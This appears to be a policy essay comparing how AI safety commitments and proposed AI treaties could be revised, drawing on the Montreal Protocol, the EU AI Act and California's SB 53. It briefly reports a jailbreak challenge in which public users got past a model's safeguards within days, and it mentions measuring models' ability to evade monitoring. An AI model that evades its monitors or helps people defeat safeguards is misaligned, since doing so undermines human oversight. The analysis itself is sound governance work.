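California's rule for updating the computing threshold is weaker than the EU's. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, taking account of scientific literature, new technology and accepted standards, but only the legislature can make the change. Scholefield and colleagues write that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the threshold. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

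The federal government briefly had a similar power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and let the Secretary of Commerce update that figure. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which shows that a power to revise a threshold is of little use if one official can abolish the threshold.

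### The revision rules compared

| Commitment | Who can change it | When a review is due | Evidence it must consider | Binds developers that disagree | Can be weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (company frameworks) | Each company | No date | None specified, but must give reasons | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | Its Board | No date | None specified | No | Yes |
| AI Act computing threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | When technology requires it | Advances in algorithms and hardware | Yes | Yes |
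| EU code of practice | AI Office leads updates | No date for the code; yearly for company frameworks | Emerging standards | No | Yes |
| SB 53 computing threshold | California legislature | Yearly from 2027 | Science, technology and standards | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 company frameworks | Each company | Yearly | None specified, but must give reasons | No | Yes |

None of these commitments has a fixed schedule for tightening safety limits, as the Montreal Protocol has for CFCs and HFCs. The AI Act's duties take effect on set dates, but the Act does not set a higher safety standard for later years. Its computing threshold comes closest to combining a review with the power to make binding changes. California requires a yearly review, but the reviewer has no power to make binding changes.

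The yearly framework reviews under SB 53 and the EU code work more like scheduled national pledges, since each company decides what to promise. Anthropic's roadmap also resembles a pledge, though it has no common deadline with other developers. If-then commitments do not fit any of the three forms well, because a stricter duty begins when a model reaches a certain capability, rather than on a date or after a vote. This suits a technology that develops unpredictably. But in a voluntary framework, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

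### Proposals for stronger rules

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one, and capability thresholds. The thresholds would bar a developer from training or deploying a more capable model without matching improvements in safety and security.

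That would turn an if-then commitment into law, and the company could no longer edit it. Parekh reports that the proposed legal waiting period is 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted voluntarily. This is consistent with the company's argument that it can accept more restraint if its competitors must do the same.

Amodei also proposes that federal law should mostly set a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas", and agrees. States could then tighten the rules but not fall below the federal standard, though Congress could still lower that standard later. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gave states less freedom. It would have let them regulate subjects outside the safety functions covered by federal law, which implies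 that they could not go further on those functions.

David Karpf doubts that the industry can be trusted to design its own restraints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject that September, he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter post about that article (2026), he adds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that outside evaluators invited by a company cannot impose them. His objection applies most strongly to the voluntary steps and less to Amodei's proposed law, which would let the government or licensed testers block a model.

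Some researchers have proposed international rules with their own timetable for revision. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which governments would meet at least once a year to review a limit on training computation. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about regulation more generally, suggest revising computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even the fastest adjustments under the Montreal Protocol took about eight months to enter into force after adoption, so governments would need a much quicker procedure to revise thresholds that often.

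## Which treaty mechanisms could work for AI safety commitments

The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten a limit for everyone in about a year, partly because they agreed in 1987 on exactly what they were limiting. Governments could copy this adjustment procedure into an AI treaty fairly easily, but finding a quantity to limit would be much harder, because nobody has a unit for AI risk that works as well as a tonne of CFCs.

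### Binding revision within an agreed scope

A government that ratified the Montreal Protocol knew that the other parties could later change the numbers for chemicals already listed, but could not bind it to limits on a new chemical without its consent. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. It might let the parties vote to change the amount of training computation that triggers the treaty's duties, how often developers must test their models, and how well developers must protect those models from theft. A new kind of duty, such as a ban on AI systems that design their own successors, would still need an amendment.

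Letting the parties tighten existing limits worked for ozone because governments could accept the worst case, a complete ban on CFCs, and companies had substitutes on the way. If the parties to an AI treaty could lower a training limit as far as they liked, they could shut down one of the world's most valuable industries, along with some military programmes. The United States and China would probably refuse to give them that power. An AI treaty could limit each revision to, say, a factor of three, a safeguard that Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lacks. But if that cap were too tight, the parties could not keep up with the technology.

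### What an AI limit would count

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone whoever makes it, and it did as much damage in 1996 as in 1987. Officials can count it at factories and borders, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air.

Training computation has some of these advantages. Large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computation as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The treaty proposals they review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, so even supporters of this measure disagree by a factor of 10,000 about where oversight should start.

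The same amount of computation also produces a better model every year. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A rule that applied California's 10²⁶ threshold to each model separately would miss all of these models.

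In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov also guessed that new methods had made training about three times as efficient in 2026, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ calculations would still need 10²⁶. If that is roughly right, governments can still identify the very strongest models by the computation used to train them, as long as they keep lowering the threshold.

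Unlike a cap on CFCs, a cap on computation becomes less strict as training methods improve if the parties leave it unchanged. If training became three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep it equally strict.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a first perplexity limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit.

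Comparing companies this way is hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that models predict text in fragments called tokens, and that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this. Developers would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI's published figures are measured on its own code.

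The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, and loss does not capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. A developer could also make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

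The ozone parties had a similar problem when companies switched to HFCs. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites this as an example of environmental treaties working against each other. The parties eventually limited HFCs too, but AI developers could change their methods much faster than chemical companies changed their products.

Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. But capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Without equal units, a target such as "20 per cent below the baseline" means nothing for AI capability. A rule against models above a certain score can work without equal units, because people only need to agree which models are above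 that score. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore borrow the power to move a limit, but probably not the percentage schedules.

Governments could instead limit the computation that companies use for research. Tadepalli (2026) favours such limits in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The paper uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45. Under this formula, halving the computation would slow progress by about 27 per cent, but if AI systems then doubled effective research labour, progress would be slightly faster than before the cut. Regulators would also have to know how each company allocates its chips. Anthropic has begun to disclose its own allocation voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

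### Making a safety case stricter

If governments want to limit risk more directly, they can require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has no natural unit either, but a regulator could make the requirement stricter by covering more kinds of harm, demanding longer tests, assuming more skilled attackers, letting outsiders judge the argument or lowering the acceptable chance of disaster.

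Lowering the acceptable chance of failure looks most like tightening an ozone limit, because both lower a number. But tests can't confirm that a chance is very small. To be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 300,000. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attempt the evaluator thought of.

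Hours of testing are easier to count but can also mislead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Developers could once argue more simply that their models were too weak to be dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that models are now reaching the top of the tests that supported this claim. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help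 a novice make a weapon.

The most practical approach is probably for the treaty to set out three increasingly strict levels of procedure. At the first level, a developer would test its own model. At the second, outside evaluators with full access would repeat the tests. At the third, the developer could not continue until those evaluators accepted its safety case. An adjustment could then move a class of models up a level, and anyone could check whether the developer had followed the procedure. However, a developer could complete every step and still have a dangerous model.

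The strictness of a treaty depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose draft treaty Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Developers would then have to hold back a model if its test results were inconclusive, but they could release it if regulators had to prove danger. Changing the burden of proof could tighten the rules more than any change to a threshold, so the parties should probably settle it in the original treaty rather than leave it to a later vote.

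### How much changes during one revision

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least twelve months: six for governments to consider the proposal and six after the formal notice. Current AI systems change a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes in half of attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person, and finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in twelve months.

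The table applies the same arithmetic to other procedures. The last column assumes that progress is only half as fast.

| Procedure | Months | Rise in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month to consider a proposal, one month after adoption | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| EU threshold change, after the Commission adopts it | 3–6 | 1.8–3.2 times | 1.3–1.8 times |
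| Montreal adjustment, minimum | 12 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Montreal adjustment, with two months to issue the notice | 14 | 15 times | 3.8 times |
| Kigali Amendment, adoption to entry into force | 26 | About 150 times | 12 times |

The best public models can now complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If that limit rose tenfold, they could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Such a rise could easily take a model from helping with part of a cyberattack to running the whole operation, although it would not make the model ten times as dangerous.

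Over a five-year cycle like that of the Paris Agreement, the trend would make tasks about 100,000 times longer, so that one would take a person more than a thousand years. This is useless as a forecast, because nobody knows how long the trend will last or whether the measure means anything at that length, so the past is a better guide. In June 2026, Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produced most of the code at the leading AI developers. A government that made a five-year pledge in 2021 would have been due to renew it only after that change.

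Refrigerator factories needed months to change their equipment, but a developer can start a new test much sooner, so the parties to an AI treaty could allow less time before a stricter limit takes effect. They could also let a standing committee apply a stricter limit at once and give governments six months to overturn it. A real drawback is that small countries would have less chance to study a proposal before it took effect, though they could still help to reverse it.

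Bargaining can take far longer than the formal steps. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the trade round that began in 1986. This is a good argument for starting an AI treaty with the few countries that have advanced AI developers and chipmakers.

### Scheduled expert assessments

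The Montreal Protocol's technology panel was useful largely because companies that had to cut CFCs shared what they knew with it. AI companies have less reason to share. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

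Anthropic's reason is also a reasonable objection to copying the ozone panels. Spreading knowledge of how to clean circuit boards without CFCs helped everyone comply, but spreading knowledge of how to train models efficiently would make an AI limit harder to maintain. An expert panel could give governments the details in confidence and publish only its conclusions. It would have to report much more often than every four years, as the ozone panels do, and its members might not agree. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. An AI treaty should therefore require the parties to consider an assessment before they act, as the Montreal Protocol does, but not to wait for the experts to agree.

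### Voting by two groups of states

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol needs separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries, so neither group can impose limits on the other. Because both groups are large, no single country could block a change in a vote.

The obvious voting groups for AI would be states with frontier developers and states without them. But the first group might contain only the United States and China, in which case each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

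The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a 35-member board with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). If an AI board with the same numbers required a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, the 22 other members would need votes from at least two of the 13 advanced countries to pass a decision, and no country could block one alone.

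The United States or China might leave an AI treaty if the other members outvoted it. But requiring consensus can let one member block updates. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has done this to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use technology. AI changes so fast that lists nobody can update would soon become useless.

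### Dated steps

The Montreal Protocol sets dates for its steps in advance, so companies can plan for them and they take effect without another vote. This approach would suit AI safety requirements that developers know how to meet but find expensive. For example, governments could set one year for outside testing to become mandatory and another for stronger protection against theft. A deadline might also push companies to develop better security, just as the expectation of limits on CFCs led companies to finish developing substitutes. The case of methyl bromide shows that this can't be relied on.

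Dates work less well for limits on what models can do, because the pace of progress can change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss passes from about 0.7 to 0.68. That drop would take eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one. A schedule written in 2025 from the earlier trend would already be badly wrong.

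Limits on capability would work better if each took effect when a model reached a measured level, as in if-then commitments. The treaty would then need someone other than the developer to decide when a model had reached that level.

### Trade restrictions and funding

Parties to the Montreal Protocol could credibly threaten non-members with a trade ban, because CFCs were a tiny share of world trade. An AI treaty could restrict non-members' purchases of advanced chips, and perhaps their access to data centres. The concentrated supply chain for chips makes this more practical than a carbon tariff on everything made with fossil energy.

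But the chip trade is enormous, so such a ban would be expensive for members, and a large country outside the treaty could build its own chip industry. The ban would also weaken as developers learned to train good models with fewer chips. Another user in the discussion of Kaplan's figures argued that covert projects were now easier than one treaty plan had assumed. Trade law is a further obstacle. Cihon and colleagues write that fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules has led environmental treaties to avoid trade measures.

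The Multilateral Fund helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty by paying the extra cost of switching chemicals. Many countries that might join an AI treaty late have no frontier AI industry to convert, so they would want access to the technology more than compensation. Wasil and colleagues give two precedents for this kind of incentive. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry.

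An AI fund could similarly offer computing power, tested models and training for evaluators. This would probably attract many governments, but it could also spread the abilities that the treaty was meant to control. Helping refrigerator factories switch away from CFCs did not create this problem. The fund would also do little to persuade the United States or China, which can pay for their own AI.

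### Self-set pledges with review

Letting countries set their own targets brought almost every government into the Paris Agreement, but countries have not reliably tightened their pledges. Cihon and colleagues argue that accommodating the United States weakened the agreement's requirements for everyone. Negotiators of AI safety commitments could face the same choice between broad participation and strong commitments, since the states that lead in AI may be the most opposed to international rules.

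AI companies already make this kind of pledge in their safety frameworks. Outsiders can't easily compare the pledges, and each company has a strong incentive to start with a weak one, because promising more than its competitors may lose it customers. Karpf describes the current situation as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money.

Voluntary steps can at least happen fast. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026, and twelve days later Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. This resembles the laboratory games in which people gave more when they could give in small steps. Publishing a chart is easy, though, and neither company has yet bound itself to stop at a particular loss. Pledges seem most useful for building up shared measurements that a binding agreement could use later.

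### When to relax a limit

Governments that start with a strict limit also need to decide when to relax it. Finke asks how they should do so in a scenario where NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training computation but cannot physically shut down one another's data centres. The paper calls any agreed trigger for raising the cap a "relaxation condition".

Finke judges each condition by whether it reflects the true level of risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell that it has been met (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves states (sovereignty) and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully (precedent). Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty.

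| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
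| Conditions to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition, progress in preparedness, is hard to specify. Governments could ask an expert council whether AI had become safe enough, but they might disagree with it about which risks matter. They could also set technical goals, such as a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain, but no such goal would be enough alone. A record without incidents is easier to check, but a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Safe behaviour under the cap is also weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

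Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider gaining enough chips to catch up. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

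Starting with a restriction makes sense when revision is slow, because any delay leaves the stricter rule in place. But Finke's default seems risky because the cap apparently lapses, as Kyoto's targets did, if the parties can't agree even on an extension. A government that wanted the cap to end would only have to keep disagreeing. Keeping the cap until the parties adopted new conditions would remove the incentive to block agreement, though some states might then refuse to sign.

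An unchanged cap would also become less restrictive over time. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would let AI progress continue under it. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same cap would allow models that would have taken 243 times the permitted computation at the start. The new organisation might need to lower the cap long before deciding when to raise it.

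A conditional treaty avoids setting one date for everyone. Scholefield and colleagues propose that any model above a computation threshold should undergo audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Under Tolga Bilge's stricter draft treaty, which they review, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ calculations, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

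Under the conditional treaty, a developer that showed its model was safe could continue without waiting for a worldwide decision. But the institutes would have to make decisions that their tests can't fully support. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes would also belong to governments that might want their own companies to win.

### How far the ozone comparison holds

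Finke finds the ozone treaties useful but would reverse their order. Under the Vienna Convention, governments researched the problem first and set limits later. Because AI is advancing much faster than ozone depletion did, Finke would set limits first and then research the conditions under which they could be relaxed. Cihon and colleagues also draw on environmental treaties, mainly as a warning about slow negotiations and institutions that cannot adapt. They suggest periodic renegotiation and clauses that make rules expire, though a government that disliked the rules could then wait for them to lapse.

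Wasil and colleagues look to security agreements instead, because AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses. Security agreements are the better comparison for verification. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to a treaty that banned them but had no inspections, and defectors eventually exposed the programme. Distant monitoring stations can't detect a secret training run the way they can detect gas emissions, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or monitored chips from the start.

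Security treaties are a weaker model for revising limits than the Montreal Protocol. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty has since expired. Montreal's parties tightened their limits repeatedly without negotiating a new treaty. An AI treaty could combine inspections from arms control with Montreal's procedure for adjusting limits.

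A few companies build the most advanced AI models, as a few companies made CFCs, so governments know whom to regulate. But the models are becoming useful across the economy, as fossil fuels are, and companies expect to earn far more from them than DuPont did from CFCs. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a way to build equally capable models that are reliably safe. Finke notes that many developers treat provable safety as out of reach, so AI companies don't yet have a safer product they would profit from switching to.
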